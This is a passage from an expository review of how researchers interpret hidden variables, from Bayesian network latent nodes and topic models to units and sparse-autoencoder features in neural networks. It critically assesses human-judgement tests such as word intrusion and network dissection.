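Liu and colleagues note that undoing it is an ill-posed problem, since many lists of concepts produce the same representation. This is the problem of the school tests on a larger scale. They address it by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one text. They tested the method on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, using 27 sets of text pairs that differ in one concept. For each concept, they trained a classifier with labels and compared its estimate with the best match among the components recovered without labels. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activations into separate components. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two estimates share a little over half of their variance. Across 113 further classification datasets,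 the new method often did better than sparse autoencoders when it had few examples to learn from, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The theorem's diversity condition is mild. Its second condition is less believable, because it requires the text so far to almost completely determine the value of every concept. That may be roughly true near the end of a long article, but the opening words of a story leave its topic, tone and even tense undetermined.

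The third condition is that a single token, without its context, must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each concept can go with many different tokens. But "goalkeeper" makes sport much more likely, and "were" gives a good deal of information about tense and number. An earlier version of the theorem, in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), includes a similar condition with the same defence. In that version, the entries of A are built from the differences between tokens that the condition requires to be small. The condition therefore shrinks both the error in the formula and the part that carries the concepts, and it is hard to tell how much of that part remains in a real model.

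Both versions also assume that training has found the true next-token probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that this kind of exactness is fragile. The earlier paper's result applies only to the last layer, whereas much research on the internals of language models concerns the layers before it. The correlations on real models are better evidence for the formula than the proof is, though they cover only 27 concepts that people chose in advance.

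### Variables that nobody has a word for

Identifiability theorems compare a learned variable with another variable, such as the one that generated the data or the one in Bob's model, and not with a human vocabulary. Liu and colleagues define their concept variables as human-interpretable, but their proof doesn't use that part of the definition, so it would also hold for hidden variables that no human had ever thought of.

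Joshi and colleagues accept this consequence. They compare a model's internal structure to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. New ways of probing a model may reveal distinctions that people never had a reason to draw, and describing them may require new words. They also warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto unfamiliar structure.

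Suppose general ability had varied more than usual in the second country, so that the data favoured G and D over V and N. D would then be as well determined as a hidden variable can be. D is high when a pupil does better in arithmetic than in reading. Teachers have no everyday word for this, but they could learn one quickly, because D affects only two tests and can be described in one sentence. A hidden variable in a language model may affect the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens, and no theorem guarantees that it can be described in a sentence, or even a page.

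## Hidden variables that Bayesian networks have found in real data

A learned Bayesian network with a few dozen nodes is a good place to look for variables that nobody has a word for, because people can inspect all of its connections. Researchers have published several such networks, along with the names they chose for the hidden nodes. Knowing how nodes get their meaning in networks built by hand helps in judging those names.

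### Defining a node before giving it a probability

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013; first presented in 1987) describes a network of about 30 nodes for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. Henrion built it by interviewing a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years. After drawing the graph, they defined every level of every node before the expert estimated any probabilities, because an estimate for an undefined event is ambiguous. For example, "temporary damage" to a tree meant 25% less fruit this year, and "permanent damage" meant 60% less this year and 15% less in all later years.

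Decision analysts have a standard check for such definitions, the clarity test, which comes from the engineer Ronald Howard. He wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test makes sure "we know what we are talking about". It uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every past, present and future fact but has no judgement. A node passes if the clairvoyant could state its value without asking what it means.

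In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) explained that a node called "cardiovascular status" is too vague. It could mean a patient's average blood pressure over a week or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain, and it could refer to next year or the year after. They suggested replacing it with the average diameter of the major coronary arteries, as measured by angiography (an X-ray of the blood vessels) one year from now.

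An expert can define a hidden node too. Henrion's pathologist first said that cold winters without snow cover caused both cold stress in an orchard and reports of cold stress in the region. In a Bayesian network, this means that someone who knows the weather records learns nothing more about the orchard from the reports. The pathologist later decided that this was wrong. When he and Henrion discussed it, they realised that he had been assuming a further variable, whether trees in the region had actually suffered cold stress. Nobody could observe this directly, but adding it as a node solved the problem. Algorithms use the same clue, a dependence between observed nodes that the network does not explain, to propose hidden nodes, but the pathologist could also say what the missing variable was.

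He also learned from the finished network that he had overestimated the value of treating trees with fungicide in some typical cases. A detailed look at the calculation convinced him that the network's figure was correct. It would have been hard to convince him if he couldn't interpret the nodes.

Other readers of a hand-built network don't always get this benefit. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) found that researchers rarely described how they got a network's structure from experts. It recommended publishing a table that describes each variable and its possible states.

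### Parent "quality" in the college-plans data

A learned hidden node has no definition at first. Heckerman's *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (1996, corrected 2020) works through an example using data from a study that Sewell and Shah published in 1968. The data consist of five facts about each of 10,318 final-year high-school students in Wisconsin: their sex, socioeconomic status and IQ, whether their parents gave them much encouragement, and whether they planned to go to college.

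Heckerman first compared networks without hidden nodes. The best ones had an arrow from socioeconomic status to IQ. He found this suspicious, so he tried replacing the arrow with a hidden node, H, in several positions and with two to six values. He ranked the networks by marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the possible settings of a network's tables. Two networks with H tied for the highest marginal likelihood, far above that of any network without it.

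In one of them, H affects both status and IQ, and Heckerman suggested that it might be something like parent "quality". In the other, status affects H and H affects IQ, and he thought that H helps to capture the order of the categories. Status and IQ each had four levels from low to high, but the model treats the levels as unordered categories. A table that gives the probability of each IQ level for each level of status needs 12 free numbers. If status affects IQ through a hidden node with two values, the two tables need only 4 + 6 = 10. This works well if rising status shifts students steadily from one pattern of IQ scores towards another, which is more likely when the levels have an order. On this reading, H compensates for a limitation of the model and needn't stand for anything in the students' lives.

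Reversing the arrow between H and status doesn't affect how well the network fits the data, so the data give no reason to prefer either network. The choice matters in practice, though, because raising a family's socioeconomic status should change the children's IQ if status affects IQ through H, but not if H is a common cause of both.

Heckerman thought one could prefer the common cause on prior grounds, so the name "parent quality" depends on background knowledge about families as well as on the data. Even in that network, he noted, H also helps to capture the order of the categories, so the name describes only part of what the node does. The name would also fail the clarity test, because the clairvoyant could report what the parents earned or how often they read to their children, but would have to ask what "quality" meant.

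### Inserting hidden nodes automatically

Heckerman chose where to put H because one arrow looked wrong to him. His tutorial also mentioned a more general approach: find groups of nodes that all depend on one another, and try to explain each group by a single hidden cause. Elidan, Lotner and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Discovering Hidden Variables* (2000).

Suppose that three causes affect a hidden node, which in turn affects three symptoms. This network has six arrows, and if every node has two values, its tables contain 17 free numbers. Without the hidden node, each cause needs an arrow to each symptom, and the symptoms need arrows among themselves, for a total of 12 arrows and 59 free numbers. A dense cluster of arrows in a learned network may therefore mean that a hidden node is missing. The algorithm looks for such clusters in four steps.

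1. It learns a network of the observed variables in the usual way.
2. It finds triangles of connected nodes and enlarges each one, as long as every member stays linked to at least half of the group.
3. It replaces the arrows into the group with arrows from a new hidden node, and turns the group's outside parents into parents of that node.
4. It searches for better arrangements of the arrows and keeps the hidden node if the network's score improves.

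Elidan and colleagues applied the algorithm to the daily movements of 20 large American technology stocks over 1,516 trading days, with each movement recorded as up, down or no change. It added a hidden node with arrows to Microsoft, Intel, Dell, Cisco and Yahoo. When the node has one value, all these stocks are more likely to rise, and when it has the other, they are much more likely to stay the same. The researchers read the two values as a "strong" and a "stationary" market. This is a natural reading, although neither value describes a falling market. Many arrows between individual stocks remained, so the node explains only part of what the stocks have in common.

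The second real dataset described 2,302 tuberculosis patients in San Francisco, and the hidden node learned from it was much harder to name. One of the node's values covered both a large group of older, HIV-negative Asian patients born abroad and a large group of younger, HIV-positive black patients born in the United States. Most of the nodes that depended on the hidden node also depended directly on the HIV test result, so the network could still make different predictions for the two groups.

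The tuberculosis node is polysemantic, the term neural network researchers use for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Elidan and colleagues believed that a third value would have separated the groups. If so, the node mixed them because it had too few values. The network's inference procedure was known, but a doctor could follow a calculation through the node correctly and still need the HIV result to know which kind of patient it referred to.

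The researchers also tested the algorithm on data generated from two known networks, one for assessing drivers' insurance applications and one for monitoring patients in intensive care. They hid one central variable at a time, such as the driver's age or the patient's heart rate. In 12 of 13 cases, the learned network had a better Bayesian score than the true network, but the true networks were significantly better at predicting new data.

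The algorithm can find a network that scores higher than the true one because it searches many candidates, and some happen to fit chance patterns in a limited sample. With real data, researchers don't know the true network, so a high score is weak evidence that an inserted hidden node stands for something real. Predictions on new data are a better guide, but neither measure shows whether the inserted node takes the same values as the variable the researchers hid.

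### Syndromes in traditional Chinese medicine

Several groups have compared learned hidden nodes with the syndromes of traditional Chinese medicine, which the theory already names but nobody observes directly. Practitioners infer a syndrome from a patient's symptoms, and the theory attributes the symptoms to the syndrome.

These comparisons use latent trees, which are tree-shaped Bayesian networks with observed variables at the tips and, usually, hidden ones inside. *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications* (Mourad, Sinoquet and colleagues, 2014) traces an early form to the study of evolution. There the tips are living species and the inner nodes are their extinct ancestors, so biologists know what kind of thing a hidden node represents before they see any data. According to the survey, researchers abandoned an earlier name, "hierarchical latent class model", because the model doesn't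 inherently reveal a hierarchy. The earlier name was therefore a small case of McDermott's wishful mnemonics.

An algorithm chooses the shape of the tree, the number of hidden nodes and the number of values for each, usually by maximising the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = log P(data) − (d/2) · log N

Here P(data) is the probability of the data under the best-fitting tables, d is the number of free parameters and N is the number of patients. With 2,600 patients, an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises the first term by at least 3.9. The formula does not measure whether a person could recognise the result.

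Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models and Statistical Foundation for Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2007), applied the method to 2,600 records from communities of elderly people. Each record rated 35 symptoms as absent, light, medium or severe, and none contained a diagnosis. The best tree had 14 hidden nodes. One was connected to cold limbs, a cold lower back and intolerance of cold. A second connected that node to loose stools and undigested grain in the stool. Traditional Chinese medicine groups these five symptoms in the same way, attributing the first three to "kidney yang failing to warm the body" and the other two to a resulting disorder of the spleen, so the researchers named the hidden nodes accordingly. They named seven of the 14 nodes this way and concluded that they had provided "statistical validation" for the theory.

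Zhang illustrated the reasoning with something he saw one night, when the light in several nearby apartments changed colour and brightness in step. He inferred a common cause, that the residents were all watching the same television channel. He conjectured that ancient doctors had likewise noticed symptoms occurring together and introduced syndromes to explain them. A neighbour could confirm the television explanation by turning on a set, but kidney yang cannot be checked as directly.

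The agreement is some evidence for the doctrine, because nobody told the algorithm which symptoms belonged together, and a link between feeling cold and having loose stools isn't obvious. Other groups are weaker evidence, because a doctor who had never heard of the doctrine would also expect swollen legs to go with a swollen face, and frequent urination by day to go with frequent urination at night. That doctor might call the corresponding nodes "fluid retention" and "poor bladder control", and the data would support those names equally well. The records show which symptoms occur together, but not whether a deficiency of kidney yang causes them.

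The researchers also knew which categories they were looking for. They had chosen the 35 symptoms because practitioners use them to diagnose kidney deficiency, and they acknowledged that finding a node they could interpret as kidney deficiency was no surprise. They judged the other matches themselves, sometimes generously. For example, they described one value of the bladder node as "light" failure to control the bladder, although the most typical patient with that value had severe night-time urination.

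The researchers also counted agreement in favour of the doctrine without counting disagreement against it. According to the doctrine, insomnia and vertigo can each result from either of two syndromes, but the tree connected them to only one. The researchers blamed the restriction to trees, which is reasonable, since each symptom in their model connects to only one hidden node.

Matching hidden nodes to known syndromes was harder in a later study, *Identification of Chinese medicine syndromes in persistent insomnia* (Yeung, Chung and colleagues, 2016), which also involved Nevin Zhang from the kidney study. The researchers used a 93-item checklist with 142 patients in Hong Kong who had persistent insomnia and a history of depression. The best tree had 18 hidden nodes, 13 of which represented groups of features that tended to occur together. Two of the researchers compared these groups with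 the ten syndromes that earlier studies had most often associated with insomnia.

For seven of the 13 groups, no single syndrome included all the features, so the researchers generally divided the features among several syndromes. One node was connected to a heavy head, a feeling of distension in the head and difficulty falling asleep, and they assigned these three symptoms to three different syndromes. They still concluded that the hidden variables "matched our understanding of CM [Chinese medicine] syndromes". With ten broad syndromes to choose from and the freedom to combine them, they could probably have found a match for almost any group. A better test would mix the learned groups with random ones and ask practitioners to name them all without knowing which were which. Researchers have run similar tests on topic models, which group words instead of symptoms.

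The categories are also in dispute. Yeung and colleagues wrote that definitions of the syndromes are imprecise and vary between textbooks, and that it is unclear whether the syndromes correspond to anything real. A node that matches a syndrome may still be intelligible to practitioners, who know how to use the syndrome's name. In that sense, a node can match a human concept even if the concept matches nothing in the body. But the node isn't grounded in a bodily condition until someone establishes what that condition is.

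Yeung and colleagues mention a study of patients with chronic lung disease in which those diagnosed with kidney deficiency had lower bone density than the others. If a hidden node learned from a symptom checklist also predicted bone density, that would be evidence that it tracks something beyond how people answer questions about their symptoms.

### Names proposed by language models

Language models can now do the naming, as xuan expected in 2022. In *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first use a conventional algorithm to learn a causal graph with unnamed hidden nodes. Two language models then propose what a hidden node might be, based on the variables around it, and a third combines their answers. The system searches research papers, Wikipedia and medical databases for evidence that the proposed variable is connected to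 its neighbours, and the models revise their proposals using the results. The naming depends on the labels of the observed nodes, which the graph's calculations ignore.

The researchers tested the system on hospital data about lung-cancer screening and pain after surgery. It named between 75% and 83% of the hidden nodes correctly, and no rival system exceeded 55%. These percentages come from very few nodes. The two cancer graphs had six and four hidden nodes, and the pain graph had four, so 83% means five out of six.

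The hospital data included no correct answers, so the researchers treated the consensus of five medical experts who assessed the system's proposed names as the truth. The experts could tell whether a name was medically plausible for a node in that position, but plausibility doesn't establish that the node's values follow the named variable. People may also accept a suggested name they would not have thought of themselves.

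Two public datasets, about multitasking and burnout among teachers, provided a test that didn't rely on this panel. The system was 50% and 58% accurate on them, compared with 50% and 56% for the best rivals, so its lead was far smaller than on the hospital data. One possible reason is that the experts were lenient towards its answers. Another is that the rivals could draw on published studies of the public datasets, whereas the hospital data were new.

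The search for evidence is a limited check on the names given to hidden nodes. In the main hospital tests, the system found genuine evidence for only 33% to 45% of the connections that involved a hidden node. When it does find evidence, several names may fit. For example, if a hidden node affects both coughing and lung function, research papers would support calling it "smoking" or "air pollution". Agreement between the language models adds little support for a name, because their training partly rewards each model for giving answers similar to the combined answer.

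The researchers could check some names directly against data they had not used. The cancer-screening data had 230 variables, and they used only 12 or 22 of them. If the system called a hidden node "smoking history" and the unused data included smoking history, they could compare each patient's record with the value that the network inferred. They could also remove a known variable, as Elidan and colleagues did, and see whether the system restored both its name and its values. Checking a variable that nobody had recorded would require going back to the patients and measuring it.

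## Experiments in which people judge what a learned node means

The researchers who matched hidden nodes to Chinese medicine syndromes also decided how good the matches were. Experiments on topic models separate these two jobs. The experimenter adds a wrong item to a node's description and asks other people to find it. If the description makes no sense to them, they can only guess.

### Topics as hidden variables

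A topic model is usually a Bayesian network that explains which words occur in which documents. In the best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a probability distribution over all the words in the vocabulary. Each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. For every position in the document, the model draws a topic from this mixture and then a word from that topic.

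Suppose an article about cinema finances is 70% film and 30% business, and "market" has a probability of 0.001 in the film topic and 0.02 in the business topic. The chance that any given word in the article is "market" is then 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067.

The data contain only the words. An algorithm infers the topics and the mixtures from them, with no information about which subjects the newspapers cover. An analyst usually chooses a label such as "film" just by reading the topic's most probable words.

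### Finding the intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced a test of such labels called word intrusion.

1. Choose a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word with a low probability in this topic but a high one in some other topic. A word that was rare everywhere would be too easy to spot.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person which one does not belong.

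Most people who see "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick "apple". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they have nothing to go on. A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

model precision = (1/S) · Σ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of people, iₛ is the word that person s picked and ω is the true intruder. The term 1(iₛ = ω) equals 1 when person s picked the intruder and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight people find the intruder, the precision is 0.875. Guessing would give about 0.17.

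A topic can score low even when people see a theme in it. One topic learned from the New York Times had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real intruder. The seven evidently saw a political theme in the other four words.

A companion task, topic intrusion, tests the topic mixtures. People read the title and opening sentences of a document, see four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words, and pick the one that doesn't belong. Three of the topics have the largest shares in the document, and the fourth, the intruder, has a small share. Each person's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's share to the share of the topic they picked, and the experimenters average these scores. A right answer scores 0. If the intruder makes up 1% of the document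 and someone picks a topic that makes up 20%, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored badly.

### Prediction and coherence in topic models

Chang and colleagues compared three models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture separately. In LDA, the mixtures follow a common distribution, and the correlated topic model (CTM) also allows for topics that tend to occur together. The researchers fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 New York Times articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns, which had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge from people in early trials. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, did each job.

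The researchers also set aside a fifth of the documents and measured how well each model predicted their words. The CTM usually did best, giving the words in these documents the best average rank in five of the six comparisons, although it had the highest likelihood in only three. But its topics scored worst on both of the tasks given to people, and LDA's usually scored best on word intrusion.

Chang and colleagues concluded that likelihood and human scores are negatively correlated. They supported this with downward-sloping trend lines but gave no correlation coefficient. Each line is based on only three points, one for each size of a model, and the topic intrusion scores for LDA and pLSI hardly changed with size. The results are good evidence that better prediction doesn't guarantee more coherent topics, but weak evidence that it makes them less coherent.

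They also suggested that the CTM may have scored badly because some intruders came from topics closely related to the one being judged. A word from a topic about painting, for example, would be hard to spot among words about sculpture. If this happened often, the CTM's topics may have made as much sense as LDA's despite the bad score.

### Automatic scores that disagree with people

Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers turned to formulas. The most popular, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often two of a topic's top words, a and b, appear near each other in a large body of text:

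NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

If two words each appear in 1% of short stretches of text and appear together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and their NPMI is log 10 / log 1000, or one third. A topic's score combines the NPMI values for all pairs of its top words.

Researchers had checked this score against human judgements for older models such as LDA, and then used it to judge newer neural network models. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. Every paper reported more coherent topics, but none had asked people to judge the topics.

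They then ran the missing experiment, comparing LDA with two neural models. They calculated that a reliable comparison needs at least 15 people per topic, so Chang's eight were too few. One neural model, Dirichlet-VAE, had by far the best NPMI. People found its intruders most often, but they preferred LDA when asked to rate how well the words in each topic went together. Even with the best automatic score, about a fifth of the differences it detected between models did not appear in the human scores.

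Part of the disagreement came from obscure vocabulary. People knew the words in LDA's topics over 90% of the time, but those in Dirichlet-VAE's topics only 70% of the time. A list of rare naval terms can have a high NPMI because the words nearly always occur together, even if the list means nothing to most readers.

The human tests can also miss topics that people would recognise. One LDA topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", which anyone who reads the New York Times will recognise from its property listings, yet only 23% of people found the intruder, barely better than guessing. A topic made of words from death notices also scored 23%, although people gave it an average rating of 2.6 out of 3. Whether a node matches a human concept can therefore depend on which people the experimenter asks and how.

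In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) had philosophy students, who were better-informed judges, look for intruders in topics learned from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. The study compared six methods, some of which just group similar documents. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence score, but the students were least accurate on its topics, at 69%. They were most accurate on BERTopic's topics, at 90%, although its automatic score was the second lowest.

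The students in this study did slightly worse when the intruder was close in meaning to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145), but correcting for this did not change the ranking of the methods. Those methods did not include the CTM, so its poor result could still be due to intruders that were close in meaning to the topic's words.

Prouteau and colleagues added a task to test whether topics are distinct. Students saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec, which did worst on word intrusion, did best on this task. A method can apparently separate its topics well without making each one easy to recognise, but the students agreed with one another much less on this task, and the margins of error were wide.

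### From word lists to documents

Social scientists use topics to classify documents, so they need more than a coherent word list. For example, a researcher might study whether donations from drug companies change what politicians talk about. The same topic could be labeled "healthcare" or "medical research", and the choice would change the study's conclusion.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests topics by having people apply them to documents. A person sees 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic, writes a label, and then judges how well the label fits seven more documents. If these judgements track the share of the topic that the model assigned to each document, the label describes what the node does across documents.

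The researchers tried this on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills before the US Congress. LDA, by then about 20 years old, did at least as well as two newer methods. NPMI was essentially unrelated to the human results. To check the task, they also made groups from Wikipedia's own categories. People agreed closely about which documents fitted these groups, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.31 to 0.37 for the topics learned from bills, so people who had seen the same evidence often understood those nodes differently.

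Hoyle and colleagues also gave the task to language models. The best were about as reliable as a randomly chosen human annotator when judging single documents. They were less successful at ranking whole topics by quality, as were individual people. The researchers pointed out that a language model replaces only one annotator, while disagreement among several annotators is a strong sign of a bad topic.

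*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) extends the automatic approach with a language model that reads a document and picks which of two models assigned it the more fitting topics. The resulting rankings agreed strongly with human ones. This method is useful for choosing between models, but the preferred model's topics may still describe the document poorly.

### Predicting which picture activates a unit

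A unit in an image network has no word list to show people, so experimenters show them pictures instead. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) treats interpretability as something to measure through human judgement, because nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories.

The usual task comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet, an image network trained on the more than a million labelled photographs in ImageNet. On one side of the screen, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit, and on the other, nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme. People had to pick the one that strongly activated the unit,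 which they would get right half the time by guessing.

The experiment compared ordinary photographs with synthetic images as reference pictures. An algorithm had adjusted the synthetic images until they activated the unit as strongly as possible, and many researchers had used such images to explain what units detect. People were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference pictures, their accuracy was close to chance. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had chosen as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

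Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding. The main result came from only ten participants. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later ran a far larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which covered 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all quality checks.

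The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million pictures and others from 400 million. They classified from about 60% to 85% of pictures correctly. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, the more accurate networks tended to be harder to interpret.

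Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the photographs that had the most extreme activations with some from the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it dropped almost to chance. A person may therefore recognise the few pictures that activate a unit most and still understand little about how it responds to the rest.

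### A flaw in the two-choice task

People can also pass this test without knowing what a unit detects. If the weakly activating pictures all show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a person can choose the other by elimination.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating reference pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about what it detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% on another, ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the earlier study, with 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when the scores are measured from these new baselines.

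This casts more doubt on comparisons between networks than on the finding that people do better than chance. It also affects automatic measures. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a score that needs no participants and correlates well with existing human results. But if people did well on some networks partly by elimination, a score that matches their results may contain the same error.

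Testing single units may also be the wrong approach. A network can represent a variable as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many units' activations, and researchers call such a variable a feature. A network can store more features than a layer has units by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Single units are then often polysemantic, like the hidden node in the tuberculosis network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, explanations based on single units were less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis again, because the units are only one possible choice of axes.

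### Human tests of features

Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders applied to six image networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The researchers chose features that mattered for classifying a fixed set of pictures. People saw pictures that activated a feature, with the active regions marked. In one task, they clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new picture. In another, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

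| Network | Training data | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures without labels | 80 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 80 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
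| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

The four networks trained without labelled data are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. ViT-B's training on labelled pictures may explain some of the gap, since it learned to reproduce categories that people had chosen. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. People's confidence that they understand a node is therefore poor evidence that it matches the concept they have in mind.

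Networks that performed better on three visual tasks did not have more readable features, but with only six networks, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. Networks scored much better on readability if their features were active in small, well-defined regions, or if they grouped objects broadly as people do, for example by treating a buffalo and a spider as more alike than either is to grass. Colin and colleagues suggested that the general-purpose networks may have learned "superhuman" features, which work well but which people don't readily understand, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

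*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted word intrusion to language models. Each question contained five short passages with some words highlighted, four that activated a feature and one intruder that did not. On 56 features from a small model, human judges found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The judges were the researchers themselves, who had far more experience with such features than most people. Their scores correlated at 0.85 with those of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which usually did slightly worse.

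Paulo and Belrose tested whether people can learn a distinction from four examples, which is also how people learn many named concepts. They avoided asking for written descriptions because they think people can understand a feature without being able to put it into a few words.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same format for a network that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Of 141 features, 61 scored significantly better than chance. The researchers had chosen features that were active fairly rarely, after finding almost no clearly interpretable features among those active more often. The measured share of interpretable nodes can therefore depend heavily on which nodes researchers sample.

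### Comparing topics with units

Raw accuracies from these experiments can't be compared directly, because the chance of guessing correctly differs. If people either know the answer or pick at random among the options, the share of questions they know is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). This gives 76% for LDA, where accuracy was about 80% with six words to choose from. It gives 60% for units in image networks, where accuracy was also about 80% but with two pictures, and 56% for the language-model features.

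This somewhat favors the hidden nodes of a Bayesian network, but the comparison isn't fair. A topic is made of words, so people get a description in their own language, whereas with pictures or passages they have to work out what the examples have in common. The topic models also had at most 150 topics, while GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000 units.

In both bodies of work, models that predicted better did not have more readable nodes. The CTM usually predicted documents best but had the least coherent topics, and image networks became much more accurate without becoming easier to read. This is not surprising, because nothing in either kind of training rewards a node for being recognisable. But neither body of work shows that designers must give up accuracy to get readable nodes. For example, DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages features that are active in small regions, is among the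 most capable networks in Colin's study and scored well above DINOv2 on pointing.

### From recognising a node to knowing what it does

A coherent word list doesn't show how a model uses a topic. Hoyle and colleagues found that LDA sometimes assigned a whole document to one topic only because no other topic fitted better. An analyst who trusted the list would misclassify the document, even if everyone had found the intruder word in the list.

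Most image experiments have a similar gap, because they show people only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that explaining the strongest activations is not enough to understand a unit, and the sharp fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile supports this.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes what activates a unit from how the unit affects the network's output, and notes that studying the effect requires different methods. A person who could predict a unit's activation for every picture would still not know how the unit affects the output. For example, a unit might respond reliably to dogs' ears yet have almost no influence on whether the network answers "dog". To measure that influence, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the answer changes.

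## Tests of units and features inside neural networks

Before researchers can test part of a network by changing it, they have to decide what counts as a part. A layer with 256 units turns each input into 256 numbers, which give the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A variable could be one of these axes or a direction that combines many units. The same choice arises with the rotated factors in the school tests, where researchers could not tell from the scores which axes were right. Researchers have more evidence with neural networks, because they can inspect and change the whole calculation.

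### Single units or directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in a layer's activation space. They picked out the pictures that most activated a given unit, and then those that most activated a random direction, using only pictures the network had not seen in training. With handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The groups for random directions looked as coherent as the groups for units, and photographs in AlexNet gave the same result. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

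Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached a different conclusion. They used pictures in which people had marked the locations of 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials and colours. They tested each unit in four steps.

1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures.
2. In each picture, mark the region where the unit exceeds that level.
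3. Compare this region with the region that people marked for a concept, by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area that either covers.
4. If the best score for any concept is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

The threshold is low enough that if a unit's region and a concept's region each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels meets it. Bau and colleagues therefore also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, these raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people.

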